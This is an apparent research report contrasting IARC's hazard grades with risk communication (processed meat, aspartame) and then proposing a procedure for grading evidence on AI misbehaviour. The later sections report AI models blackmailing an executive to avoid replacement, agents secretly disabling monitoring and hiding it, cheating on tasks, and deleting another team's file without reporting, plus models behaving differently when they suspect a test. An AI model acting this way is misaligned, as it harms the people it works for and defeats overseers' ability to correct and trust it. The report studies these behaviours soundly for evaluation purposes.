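In its press release (2015), IARC said that each 50 g of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%. Kurt Straif, then head of the Monographs programme, said in the release that the risk to an individual "remains small". But the release did not include how common the cancer is, so readers could not tell from it how much an 18% increase adds to a person's risk.

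In the United States, about 3.9% of people will develop colorectal cancer at some point in their lives, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Statistics at a Glance*. Taking that as the baseline, the calculation for 1,000 people who each eat 50 g of processed meat every day is:

- **Cases at the baseline risk:** 39
- **Cases with the processed meat:** 39 × 1.18 = 46
- **Extra cases:** 7, or about one for every 140 people

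The confidence interval of 1.10 to 1.28 gives a range of 4 to 11 extra cases. The baseline is slightly too high because the average includes people who already eat processed meat. The calculation also assumes that the meat causes the whole increase.

The statistician David Spiegelhalter did the same calculation with a British baseline of 6 cases per 100 people. Full Fact's *Processed meat isn't as big a cause of cancer as smoking* (2015) quotes his result that if all 100 ate a three-rasher bacon sandwich every day of their lives, there would be about 7 cases.

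Smoking is far more dangerous than eating a bacon sandwich every day. Full Fact reports that about 1 in 100 lifelong non-smokers in the UK get lung cancer, compared with more than 20 in 100 people who smoke a pack a day. Smoking a pack a day therefore adds at least 19 cases per 100 people, while the daily sandwich adds one. Smoking also causes other cancers.

Estimated yearly deaths also differ greatly between processed meat and tobacco, though both are in Group 1. IARC's *Q&A on the carcinogenicity of the consumption of red meat* (2015) cites about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat and about 1 million from tobacco, roughly 30 times as many.

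The same document shows even more clearly that the groups don't rank dangers. If red meat does cause cancer, diets high in it could be responsible for 50,000 deaths a year, more than the estimate for processed meat. Red meat is in the lower group because scientists are less sure that it causes cancer.

### The headlines and the response

Four days before the announcement, the Daily Mail reported that global health chiefs were about to rule bacon, burgers and sausages "as big a cancer threat as cigarettes". On the day of the announcement, The Guardian placed processed meat "among most carcinogenic substances". The campaign site Meat Free Monday (2015) told readers that bacon and sausages were as hazardous to health as smoking.

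*Communicating Risk Regarding Food Consumption* (Zec, Minto and colleagues, 2019) collected press reports from that week. The Telegraph ranked processed meat alongside smoking as a "major cause of cancer", while the BBC explained that sharing a category with plutonium and alcohol did not make processed meat equally dangerous.

Within days, WHO clarified that it was not asking people to give up processed meat. Its spokesman, Gregory Härtl, told The Irish Times that the message had been "misinterpreted". He also said that having tobacco, arsenic and processed meat in the same group was a "shortcoming" of the classification.

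Sandman, who advises organizations on risk communication, puts much of the blame on IARC. He says IARC's job is to answer "How sure are you?", not "How bad is it?" Its press release nevertheless included the 18% figure, without a baseline or a comparison with smoking. IARC explained the difference between hazard and risk in a separate document that reporters had to follow a link to read.

Sandman also believes that IARC wrote the release to be misunderstood. The evidence for that is weak, since the release included Straif's statement that the individual risk was small. But whatever IARC intended, leaving out the baseline was a fault that one more sentence would have fixed.

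It's harder to say what harm the misreading did. Zec and colleagues worried that a food scare could put people out of work, and that unemployment could in turn cause deaths. They simulated ten European countries and estimated that a 0.1% loss of jobs in the processed meat industry would lead to about 27 deaths over four years. They also estimated that if 1% of people who eat a lot of processed meat cut down, there would be about 406 fewer cases of colorectal cancer a year, though the interval ran from 244 more cases to 1,057 fewer. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and the job losses are based on those in other industries that had run into trouble. According to Sandman, meat companies reported little short-term effect on sales.

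### Why NutriRECS rated the evidence "low"

In October 2019, a group called NutriRECS published a guideline that seemed to contradict IARC. The group's leaders included Bradley Johnston and Gordon Guyatt, who helped develop GRADE. They asked what would happen if adults ate three fewer servings of meat a week. The group's reviewers combined cohort studies with millions of participants and found that people who ate less meat had slightly lower rates of some cancers.

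The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence "low" or "very low". Eleven of the panel's 14 members then voted for a weak recommendation that adults keep eating as much red and processed meat as they do now.

The ratings were low mainly because GRADE starts observational studies at "low", whereas the Navigation Guide would have started them at "moderate". A relative risk of 1.18 is also far below 2, the usual threshold in GRADE for raising a rating because of a large effect. Smoking is well above that threshold, since it raises the risk of lung cancer about 20-fold (The Nutrition Source, *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*). IARC has no starting rating for human studies, so its Working Group could decide directly whether chance, bias and confounding were plausible explanations.

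The two groups also judged different things. IARC asked whether processed meat causes cancer at all, while a GRADE rating usually describes confidence in the estimated size of an effect. Someone can be fairly sure that processed meat causes some colorectal cancer and still have little idea whether eating three fewer servings a week would prevent one case per 1,000 people or ten.

Critics, including nutrition researchers at Harvard, objected that GRADE was designed for medical treatments, which researchers can test in randomized trials. Researchers can't make thousands of people eat or avoid bacon for 30 years. The largest trial NutriRECS used had assigned nearly 49,000 women to a low-fat diet or their usual one, and the two groups' meat consumption differed only modestly. Critics also said that advising people to keep eating meat contradicted NutriRECS's own results, which suggested harm.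 Some had asked the journal to withhold the papers from publication.

Critics also faulted Johnston for not disclosing with the meat guideline that an industry-backed organization had funded an earlier study he led on sugar guidelines. He replied that the funding fell outside the three-year period the journal asked about.

NutriRECS answered the main objection by saying that a lack of trials doesn't make observational studies more certain, and that people deserve to know how weak the evidence is. It also argued that a small, uncertain benefit was a poor reason to tell people to give up food they enjoy.

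NutriRECS is right about the lack of trials, but a rule that starts all observational studies at "low" makes it hard to distinguish a dozen consistent cohort studies from a few poor ones. The critics are also right that "low certainty" doesn't by itself support advice to continue eating meat. That advice also depended on a judgement about how much people value eating meat, and the panel chose not to consider the environment or animal welfare.

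Later research supports the group's view of what people want. *Values and Preferences Related to Cancer Risk* (Howatt, Prokop-Dorner and colleagues, 2021), which Johnston and Guyatt co-wrote, was a pilot study. *Health Related Values and Preferences Regarding Meat Intake* then reported a larger survey of 304 adults who were told about the cancer risks of meat. More than 75% were unwilling to stop eating red or processed meat, and over 80% of those were unwilling even to cut down. These findings are useful for deciding what to recommend, but they are not evidence about whether meat causes cancer.

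### Aspartame: hazard and risk on the same day

Aspartame is a sweetener used in many diet drinks. In June 2023 an IARC Working Group placed it in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans". This followed from IARC's table because the human, animal and mechanistic evidence was all limited. The human evidence concerned a type of liver cancer.

A separate expert committee on food additives, run by WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, assessed aspartame's risk at about the same time. It did not find the evidence of cancer in people convincing, and it kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 mg per kilogram of body weight. This is the amount a person can consume every day for life without an appreciable risk to health.

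For an adult who weighs 70 kg, the limit is 70 × 40 = 2,800 mg a day. If a can of diet drink contains 200 to 300 mg of aspartame, that person would reach the limit at about 9 to 14 cans a day, assuming they consumed no other aspartame.

WHO published the hazard grade for aspartame on 14 July 2023, together with a judgement about the risk from ordinary consumption. But Reuters had reported two weeks earlier, citing unnamed sources, that IARC was about to call aspartame a possible carcinogen, so the first stories had the hazard grade without the risk judgement. After the official announcement, much of the coverage included both, often expressing the daily limit as a number of cans.

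The number of cans was also easy to misunderstand. A University of British Columbia page correctly explains the difference between hazard and risk, but then says people would have to drink 9 to 14 cans a day to reach a level that would make aspartame carcinogenic. Nobody has found such a level. That many cans would reach the daily limit, which the committee's predecessors set in the early 1980s by taking a daily dose that had not harmed rats, 4,000 mg per kilogram, and dividing it by 100 as a safety margin. Drinking more than the limit uses up some of that margin but does not mean that cancer becomes likely.

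The same page reports that around 60% of Canadians believe aspartame increases the risk of cancer. That figure doesn't show how large they think the risk is, and it can't show how many got the idea from IARC, because people had already worried about aspartame for decades.

### How people understand the grades

Researchers have tested how people understand IARC's wording, though mostly with students or with questions about mobile phones.

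Spedden and Ryan (1992), in *Probabilistic Connotations of Carcinogen Hazard Classifications*, asked 76 graduate students of health management how certain it was, from 0% to 100%, that a chemical caused cancer if scientists called it a "possible" or "probable" human carcinogen. The average answer for "possible" was 43%. For "probable", it was 60% when students rated that term first and 70% when they had already rated "possible".

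The students disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. Only three gave "possible" a figure between 31% and 49%, and the most common answer was 50%. Even among these students, eleven rated "probable" no higher than "possible", although "probable" is the stronger grade.

In 2011 IARC classified the radio waves from mobile phones as "possibly carcinogenic" (Group 2B). In an online survey about that announcement, most participants misunderstood both the phrase and the increase in risk described in IARC's press release. They also greatly overestimated the possible risk.

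In a later experiment, Freudenstein and colleagues gave 629 people one of three texts based on the press release, according to *Generalisation increases risk perception for all sources of electromagnetic fields* (2023), a summary by ARPANSA, Australia's radiation protection agency. One group read an excerpt from the original, which implied that all sources of radio waves might cause cancer. The other two read versions that made clear the finding concerned only mobile phones. All three groups thought the sources were riskier after reading. The experiment tested clearer wording about which devices IARC meant, but it did not test an explanation of hazard and risk.

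Experts may have a reason not to admit that a hazard is uncertain. Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein (2021), in *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification*, ran three experiments with German university students. In one, students had less confidence in the assessors' competence after reading that phone radiation was only likely to cause headaches than after reading that it could cause them. In another, some students read that power lines might account for 2,400 cases of childhood leukaemia worldwide, and others read a range of 100 to 2,400. The range made no difference to their trust, fears or estimate of the risk.

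That last result is encouraging for anyone who wants to publish an uncertain risk estimate next to a hazard grade. But it also raises doubts about how much readers take in, because the bottom of the range was 24 times lower than the figure the other students saw.

Comparisons also affect how dangerous a grade sounds. After the 2011 announcement, newspapers could list mobile phones with exhaust fumes and the insecticide DDT, or with coffee and talcum powder, all of which were then in Group 2B. The website Understanding Uncertainty pointed out that both lists were accurate, but the first made phones sound dangerous and the second made them sound harmless. Reporters likewise made processed meat sound dangerous by choosing to mention tobacco and asbestos.

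People seem to absorb the simpler message that something can cause cancer. In a French survey, *Is Diet Perceived as a Cancer Risk Factor*, 74.1% of participants in 2021 thought that frequently eating processed meat could increase the risk of cancer, and 62.4% thought the same of red meat. But the question was only whether these foods could raise the risk, so someone who thought bacon was as deadly as cigarettes would have given the same answer as someone who knew how large the risk is.

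### Should hazard-only grades survive?

Alan Boobis and nine colleagues argued in 2016 that hazard-only classification is outmoded. In their view, it comes from a 1970s idea that chemicals are either carcinogens or not. Since then, toxicologists have learned much more about how substances cause cancer and at what doses. A system that ignores this can put processed meat in the same category as mustard gas. They warned that this leads to needless health scares, wasted money and the loss of useful products. They wanted an international method that considers hazard, potency and exposure together.

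Some of these critics had ties to industry, including one who worked for Syngenta, a pesticide maker. Their description of the problem is still accurate, and the meat headlines were the kind of scare they meant.

Pearce and more than a hundred colleagues published the best-known defence of IARC a year earlier, so it did not address this argument directly. They were responding to claims that Working Groups overlooked weaknesses in studies and were biased towards finding carcinogens. They found these criticisms unconvincing, and argued that some scientists will always disagree with an evaluation and that this does not mean the process has failed. They also argued that IARC's evaluations have given governments a scientific basis for protecting public health.

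*Misleading nomenclature in the IARC Monographs Programme* reports that after IARC classified tanning beds as carcinogenic, governments restricted or banned them and their use fell significantly. In that case a hazard grade was enough to prompt useful action, although governments still had to judge that the danger justified a ban.

Pearce and colleagues make a good case for hazard identification, but it doesn't fully answer Boobis, because a fair and careful process can still produce a category that people misuse. Replacing the category with a single worldwide risk grade would create a different problem, since people in some countries eat much more processed meat than people in others.

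The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports business interests, argues that IARC has failed to communicate the difference between hazard and risk, leading regulators, courts and the public to treat its grades as evidence of real-world danger. IARC has explained the difference many times, but people who see only the label "carcinogenic to humans" won't have read the explanation.

*Misleading nomenclature in the IARC Monographs Programme* suggests calling Group 1 "agents that increase cancer risk in humans" and listing "excessive consumption of red meat" in Group 2A. Adding "excessive" would at least remind readers that the amount matters, but they still wouldn't know how much is too much. Putting "risk" in the name of a hazard category might also bring back the confusion that IARC tried to end when it retitled its Monographs.

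A better solution is to publish a risk assessment with the grade, as WHO did for aspartame. This takes more work, and WHO still hasn't done it for meat. In October 2015, Härtl said that experts would start early the next year to look at how much meat people can eat in a healthy diet. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat*, published in September 2026, states that a guideline with recommended amounts is still in development.

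## Turning an AI finding into a question that can be graded

IARC and the food additives committee could assess aspartame separately because each had a precise question to answer. AI findings rarely come with such a question. Searches found no published use of IARC's or OHAT's grades on AI findings, so this report proposes its own procedure, which is untested. It follows IARC's wording except where AI models differ too much from chemicals for that wording to fit.

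### How AI researchers use "hazard" and "risk"

AI researchers often define "hazard" and "risk" as toxicologists do and then use the words loosely. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents version 1.0 of a benchmark that tests chatbots with 12,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crimes and privacy. The paper adopts the usual definitions and states that its list of hazards was not developed for assessing "the risk of actual harm". But elsewhere it defines nonphysical hazards as "risks" and calls the benchmark's results "risk and reliability measurements".

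A chatbot's AILuminate grade, from Poor to Excellent, reflects how well it resists prompts that imitate malicious or vulnerable users. To estimate risk from that grade, someone would need to know how many real users send such prompts and what they do with the answers. The grade also measures the chatbot's performance rather than the strength of the evidence, so it isn't a hazard grade in IARC's sense.

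The literature on safety cases has similar problems. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Feakins and colleagues point out that one influential paper on AI safety cases considers only catastrophes, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a badly specified goal is a hazard only when it could do that much harm. By the usual definitions, it is a hazard if it could do any harm, and the size of the harm is part of the risk.

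Feakins and colleagues define their terms carefully, but they still write that OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research cut "the risk of scheming" from over 10% to under 1%. (A model schemes if it secretly pursues goals that its developers or users don't share.) Those percentages are rates of misbehaviour in tests. The risk also depends on how often such situations arise in real use and how much harm would follow.

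Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find the same gap in how developers decide whether a model is safe to release. Developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, as a proxy for risk. But capability tests "focus on what models can do", and developers' safety frameworks are less systematic about where and how people deploy a model, which toxicologists would call exposure.

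Lawmakers and commentators also have trouble with these terms. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds that the law's risk classes rest on an abstract assessment, and that neither the original impact assessment nor later guidelines give a method for calculating risk. A use on the law's list starts out as "high-risk" whether or not anyone has estimated how likely it is to cause harm. In *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) criticize the International AI Safety Report for mistaking a taxonomy of harms for one of hazards, but they define risks as negative impacts that "will occur", which leaves out probability.

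*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* gives a clearer example of separating a hazard from its risk. The hazard is that a language model produces biased text that harms some groups more than others. The paper lists the risk separately, with a severity ("critical") and a likelihood (between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10).

Other researchers have begun to grade AI evidence, though not with IARC's categories. *AgentStripes* (2026) rates AI agents on 40 capabilities and separately records the level of evidence for each rating. A strong safeguard that a developer has only described gets a rating of 3 but an evidence level of E1, near the bottom of the evidence scale. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) argues that the field has no framework for ranking verification methods by the strength of their evidence, and proposes one. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) uses medicine's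 levels of evidence, with systematic reviews at the top and expert judgement at the bottom.

*Is There a Role for Qualitative Risk Assessment?* (2013) discusses IARC's categories as a way to describe evidence about chemicals. It notes that the categories are defined by the state of the evidence, whereas most research on words such as "probable" assumes that those words stand for probabilities. An AI hazard grade should also be defined by the state of the evidence.

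### Writing the question

The claim "models scheme" is too vague to grade. It could mean that one model did so once, that most models would if they had a reason to, or that the models people use are doing it now. Each meaning needs different evidence. The four-part form that OHAT uses forces a choice:

| Part | Chemical question | AI question |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is exposed? | Carpenters | Companies that let an AI agent change files on their servers |
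| To what? | A wood preservative | An agent built on model M, with a task that conflicts with the company's monitoring software |
| Compared with what? | Less preservative, or none | The same agent and task without the conflict |
| With which outcome? | Hearing loss | The agent switches off the monitoring and conceals it |

The gradable version of "models scheme" is about an agent built on model M that a company allows to change files on its servers. The question is whether the agent secretly switches off the monitoring software more often when its task conflicts with that software than when there is no conflict.

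The comparison matters most, and it is easy to leave out of an AI demonstration. Suppose the agent secretly switches off the monitoring in 30 of 200 test runs with the conflict. If it also does so in 28 of 200 runs without the conflict, the conflict makes little difference and the agent may just be careless. If it does so in only 2 of 200, the conflict is probably the reason. Carelessness is also a hazard, but a different one that probably needs a different remedy.

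The outcome should be defined so that two people reading the same log would agree on whether it occurred. "Conceals it" could mean that the agent leaves the change out when the company asks the agent to list everything it did. "Schemes" is harder to check because it depends on the agent's goals, which a log may not reveal. Evidence about goals belongs with the mechanistic studies.

The description of the exposure should give the exact version of the model, its instructions, its tools and any filters around it. When IARC evaluates an animal study, it considers whether the researchers clearly characterized the substance, including impurities. This mattered in the glyphosate dispute because some commercial products damaged DNA in tests where glyphosate alone did not. AI products, by contrast, will often be safer than the bare model, because a company may add filters. In both fields, a grade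 for the product doesn't automatically apply to the chemical or model alone, or vice versa.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* similarly proposes that developers specify the operating conditions for which they designed a system, as makers of self-driving cars do. It argues that without such limits nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model, because it has too many possible uses.

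One broad claim may also contain several questions, as the World Health Organization's framework for systematic reviews of chemicals illustrates. Disabling monitoring, deliberately failing a test and pretending to accept new training could all count as scheming, but evidence of one is weak evidence of the others. IARC names the organ whenever it rates human evidence "sufficient" or "limited", and an AI grade should likewise name the behaviour.

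### Sorting the evidence

Deployment evidence takes the place of human studies. Contrived scenarios and model organisms, together called "test evidence" here, take the place of animal experiments. Mechanistic evidence comes from interpretability research, which examines the computations inside a model, and from training studies, which examine how training produces a behaviour.

Deployment evidence is the most relevant to real use and currently the scarcest. Ziosi and colleagues describe three kinds: where companies use models, how people use the resulting applications, and what harm follows. Developers have published some anonymized usage statistics, but disclosure is limited. Incident databases depend largely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted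 in Computer Weekly, similarly concludes that for most risks there is still only limited systematic data on how common and severe the harms are.

IARC may consider studies of genetically engineered mice, for instance when the virus being studied normally infects only humans. AI model organisms need an extra rule: they should count as evidence of a hazard only if the behaviour is a side effect of something that could plausibly happen in ordinary training, such as learning from flawed data. A model that researchers deliberately trained to sabotage monitoring is useful for testing detectors but shouldn't count as evidence of the hazard.

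Some papers belong in more than one stream. A training study, for example, might measure how often a model misbehaves and also explain why. Reviewers should assign each result to a stream separately and count it only once. *Towards Safe World Models* has a similar rule for its own scale, which runs from direct to background evidence. One paper can supply two kinds of evidence, but reviewers must identify the result that supports each.

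### Rating each stream

The criteria below adapt IARC's wording, including "strong" as the top rating for mechanistic evidence.

| | Sufficient (or strong) | Limited | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment evidence | Logs from at least two unrelated deployments show the behaviour, and investigators can rule out human instructions, software faults and false reports with reasonable confidence | The incidents are credible, but investigators cannot rule out one of those explanations | There are no records, or they have too little detail to establish what the model did |
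| Test evidence | The behaviour is more common than in a control condition, in at least two independently designed scenarios that use the model in question | There is only one such scenario, the studies used only model organisms, or the model planned the behaviour without carrying it out | There are no tests, or they had no control condition, too few runs or no clear definition of the behaviour |
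| Mechanistic evidence | Several different methods consistently identify what produces the behaviour | The studies are few in kind, or they conflict for no apparent reason | There are few or no studies, they have serious flaws, or their results are negative |

The requirement for two scenarios comes from IARC's rule about independent animal studies. A single scenario may contain a mistake that its designers missed, and a second team writing its own scenario is unlikely to repeat it. A model that plans blackmail but never sends the message is a little like a rat that develops only benign tumours, a result IARC counts as limited evidence.

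IARC also allows exceptions for results that are hard to explain any other way, such as very unusual tumours. For AI findings, one scenario could be enough if the agent completed a long series of steps that make sense only as an attempt to escape monitoring. One deployment could be enough if its logs were complete and outsiders had checked them. Logs can make an AI incident easier to explain than a cancer, because they may record the harmful act itself, while a tumour does not show what caused it.

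When IARC assesses mechanistic evidence, it gives extra weight to experiments in which suppressing a process also suppresses tumours. AI researchers can try the same kind of test by suppressing part of a model's internal activity, or removing suspect training data, and checking whether the behaviour disappears. But they have no equivalent of the ten key characteristics of carcinogens, because they don't yet have enough confirmed cases to draw up such a list.

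The ratings can then go through a simplified version of IARC's table. The grade describes how strong the evidence is that the behaviour can occur in real use:

| Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|
| Sufficient deployment evidence, or sufficient test evidence plus strong mechanistic evidence from models in real use | Known hazard |
| Two of these: at least limited deployment evidence, sufficient test evidence, strong mechanistic evidence | Probable hazard |
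| One of these | Possible hazard |
| None of these | Not classifiable |

"Probable" also requires either at least limited deployment evidence or mechanistic evidence from a released model, not just from small research models. This condition is modelled on IARC's requirement for evidence from people or human cells.

Suppose only one team has tested the agent, and it found concealed sabotage in 30 of 200 runs with the conflict and 2 of 200 without. The test evidence is limited. If nobody has reported an incident or studied the mechanism, the hazard is not classifiable. If a second team finds a similar difference in its own scenario, the test evidence becomes sufficient and the agent becomes a possible hazard. Strong mechanistic evidence from the released model would raise the grade to "probable". None of these steps changes the 15% rate, which affects the grade only by being clearly different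 from the control rate.

### Three rules from IARC

Evaluators could give a new model the grade of its model family, as they can give a chemical the grade of its mechanistic class. This would be useful because a company may release a new version before anyone has tested it thoroughly.

The rule applies only partly to AI. IARC requires strong evidence of shared biology, and two models with nearly the same name may have been trained very differently. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) note in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that fine-tuning and new releases can change how a model makes decisions. A model should therefore inherit a grade only if its developer shows that the relevant training is largely unchanged, or if a quick repeat of the original scenarios gives similar results. The inherited grade should be no higher than "probable", as in IARC's system, and should lapse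 once researchers have tested the new model properly. A model should never inherit a reassuring result, because a small change in training could introduce the behaviour.

IARC discounts animal tumours that have no bearing on people, and graders could apply the same rule to AI findings that are artefacts of the test. For example, the scoring program may have counted a fictional story about sabotage as sabotage, or the agent's instructions may have accidentally described the monitoring software as malware.

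This rule transfers well to AI because researchers can remove the suspected artefact and rerun the test, which is much easier than altering a rat's kidney. As at IARC, the burden of proof should fall on the critic. "The model probably knew it was a test" is a hypothesis, and the critic needs evidence for it before anyone discards the result. The artefact must also be absent from real use. An instruction to finish the task at all costs, for example, is not a reason to discount a result, because real users write such instructions too. As with the rats, reviewers should discount only the affected results and check whether the rest are still sufficient.

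Finally, IARC warns that Group 3, "not classifiable", is not a finding of safety. The same grade for AI needs that warning too, and probably a stronger one. An agent that misbehaves in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without misbehaving. Tests can also be too weak. Ziosi and colleagues point out that evaluators may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will.

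If thorough tests found nothing, an AI panel could add a sentence to report that, as IARC can, but should include the version, the tools and the date. The sentence would no longer apply after a significant update.

### Is a scenario's pressure a high dose?

Contrived scenarios often put a model under unusual pressure, for example by telling it that it will be replaced or giving it a goal it can't achieve honestly. Critics may say this makes the results irrelevant, and defenders may reply that toxicologists also use conditions far more extreme than everyday life.

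OHAT lowers its confidence in a study when the study is too indirect, for instance because the researchers used fish, but not when the dose was high. This suggests asking whether the pressure in an AI test is an extreme amount of something that occurs in ordinary use, or something that doesn't occur there at all.

Researchers can vary the strength of a conflict between a task and a safety rule, much as toxicologists vary a dose. Mild conflicts probably arise in real companies all the time. Researchers could run the same scenario with no conflict, a small delay, a missed deadline and a failed project. If sabotage becomes steadily more common as the conflict grows, they have something like a dose-response relationship, and the finding from the extreme version deserves its full rating. If sabotage appears only when the agent receives a password that no company would use, reviewers should lower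 the rating, because the test is closer to an experiment on fish, which is only indirect evidence about people.

Many scenarios mix realistic and artificial conditions. Companies do replace models, and an agent with access to email might read about it. But a scenario may also leave the agent only a choice between failure and blackmail, while real agents can usually ask a person or stop work. Researchers can restore those options and run the scenario again. If the blackmail continues, the artificial restriction wasn't needed to produce it. If it stops, the result applies only to agents without those options, and researchers should state that limit in the question.

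Most pressure in these tests is probably better treated as a dose, because goals, deadlines and conflicting instructions also exist outside the laboratory. This approach has the same drawback as OHAT's method. If reviewers don't mark a study down for extreme pressure, someone must later report how much pressure ordinary use involves, or readers will assume the test was typical.

### Where the analogy fails

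The most important advantage of AI tests over animal tests is that even a contrived scenario can use exactly the model that companies deploy. Reviewers still have to judge whether the result applies to other situations, which is hard, but they don't have to judge whether it applies to another species. IARC's table may therefore be too strict here, because it gives only a "possible" grade to behaviour that several teams have seen when testing the deployed model. The lower grade is still defensible if it describes the evidence about real use, where nobody has yet seen the behaviour.

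Time is a bigger problem. An IARC review takes almost two years from announcement to full volume, and developers may replace a model several times in that period. Glyphosate is the same molecule it was in 2015, so only new evidence can make its grade outdated, but an AI model can itself change after it is graded. An AI panel would have to finish each review within weeks and put the model version and an expiry date on each grade.

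Unlike laboratory animals, models may also recognize that they are being tested. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* suggested this as a reason for low rates of risky behaviour in some of its scenarios. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might play along with what looks like a story about a rogue AI. The measured rate can therefore be too low or too high, and a larger sample won't correct it, so a clean result in an obviously artificial test deserves less weight than a clean result in a good animal study. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that small differences in prompting can strongly affect results, which is another reason to require more than one scenario.

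The last difference is that an AI developer can change the hazard itself by retraining the model, whereas a manufacturer can only reduce people's exposure to a carcinogen or stop selling it. A bad grade would be a good reason to retrain, but the developer might train the model to pass the published scenarios without removing the underlying behaviour. AILuminate's official prompts are kept confidential for this reason, as are details of the models that judge the answers. A panel that regrades a retrained model should likewise use at least one scenario that the developer has never seen.

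## Grading three published findings about AI behaviour

This section tests the procedure on three well-known claims: that models blackmail people when faced with replacement, that AI agents cheat on their tasks, and that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. The grades are provisional. They rest on the best-known studies and some of the attempts to repeat or explain them, whereas a real panel would search for every relevant study and have two people rate each one.

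### Blackmail when faced with replacement

The question to grade is whether a model that handles a company's email blackmails someone more often after learning that the company is about to replace it than without that news.

The main evidence is *Agentic Misalignment*, the study by Lynch and colleagues that the AI developer Anthropic published in June 2025. It placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. Each model had a harmless business goal and could send emails without asking anyone. From the company's emails, it learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon, and that the same executive was having an affair. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model and counted the runs in which the model used the affair as a threat. These were some of the highest rates:

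| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% |

Other models used blackmail much less. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario, so the researchers adapted it. After that, o3 blackmailed the executive in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so in 12% of runs of an adapted version.

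The scenario contained two kinds of pressure, the threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new plans. The researchers also tested each separately, and either one alone was enough to make some models blackmail. With neither, blackmail disappeared or almost disappeared. This comparison matters more to a grader than the 96%, because it suggests that these models are unlikely to blackmail just anyone whose secrets they find.

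In another experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. Suspicion of a test therefore went with less blackmail in this model. If the staged story raised that suspicion, which is an obvious objection to the whole study, the measured blackmail rate would be too low.

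But that comparison is observational, even though it comes from a laboratory, because nobody assigned the model its belief. Something else in its reasoning might have influenced both the belief and the decision, as smoking can confound a study of solvents. What a model writes about its situation may also have little to do with what determines its behaviour.

Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, repeated the blackmail scenario in 66,600 runs across ten models. Without safeguards, the models blackmailed the executive in about 39% of runs on average. When they could instead raise the problem through a channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to about 1%. This confirms the original result but suggests that much of the blackmail depended on the lack of a better option.

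*TrustMI*'s more recent tests all included an explicit threat of replacement, so they can't show how much the threat contributed.

Broader tests are less useful here. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, including 166 about scheming and 103 about whether a model accepts correction and shutdown. The models handled between 42.8% and 90.0% of the scenarios well. Those scores combine 37 behaviours, so a low score is weak evidence that a model would blackmail anyone. A high score isn't very reassuring either, because although models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others, self-preservation was an exception.

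The three streams rate as follows:

- **Deployment evidence: inadequate.** Lynch and colleagues knew of no such case in real use.
- **Test evidence: limited.** The comparison with and without pressure is convincing, but it comes from one team. Gomez reused that team's scenario, so a mistake in its design would affect both studies.
- **Mechanistic evidence: inadequate.** Too few studies have examined what happens inside a model when it chooses blackmail.

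Blackmail under threat of replacement is therefore **not classifiable**.

The rate of 96 runs out of 100 doesn't change this, because running one scenario more often, or finding a higher rate in it, can't show whether the result depends on something peculiar to the story. A single threatening email also doesn't qualify for the exception for results that are hard to explain any other way, especially when the story supplies a secret, a deadline and a villain.

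The rating is a close call. Lynch and colleagues also wrote a second scenario, in which many models leaked confidential documents to a competitor. IARC accepts two animal experiments from one laboratory if they follow different protocols. If a panel accepted the two AI scenarios on the same basis, the test evidence would be sufficient and the grade would be "possible". I think the stricter rating is better because the same people wrote both scenarios to the same pattern, and because leaking documents is a different behaviour from blackmail.

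A second team could settle this with fairly little effort by writing its own scenario and running it with and without the threat. If the same models blackmailed people more often with the threat, the hazard would become "possible". If there were also a credible incident in real use, it would become "probable". Either grade would apply to the models tested, not necessarily to the several newer generations of Claude that Anthropic has released since Opus 4.

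### Cheating on tasks

AI researchers call it "reward hacking" when a model passes the check on its work without doing the work as intended. The question here is whether recent AI agents do this more often when they have reason to expect it to succeed. The question is about these agents as a class because most of the evidence comes from studies that each tested several models.

The widest comparison of current models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the company runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large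 file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
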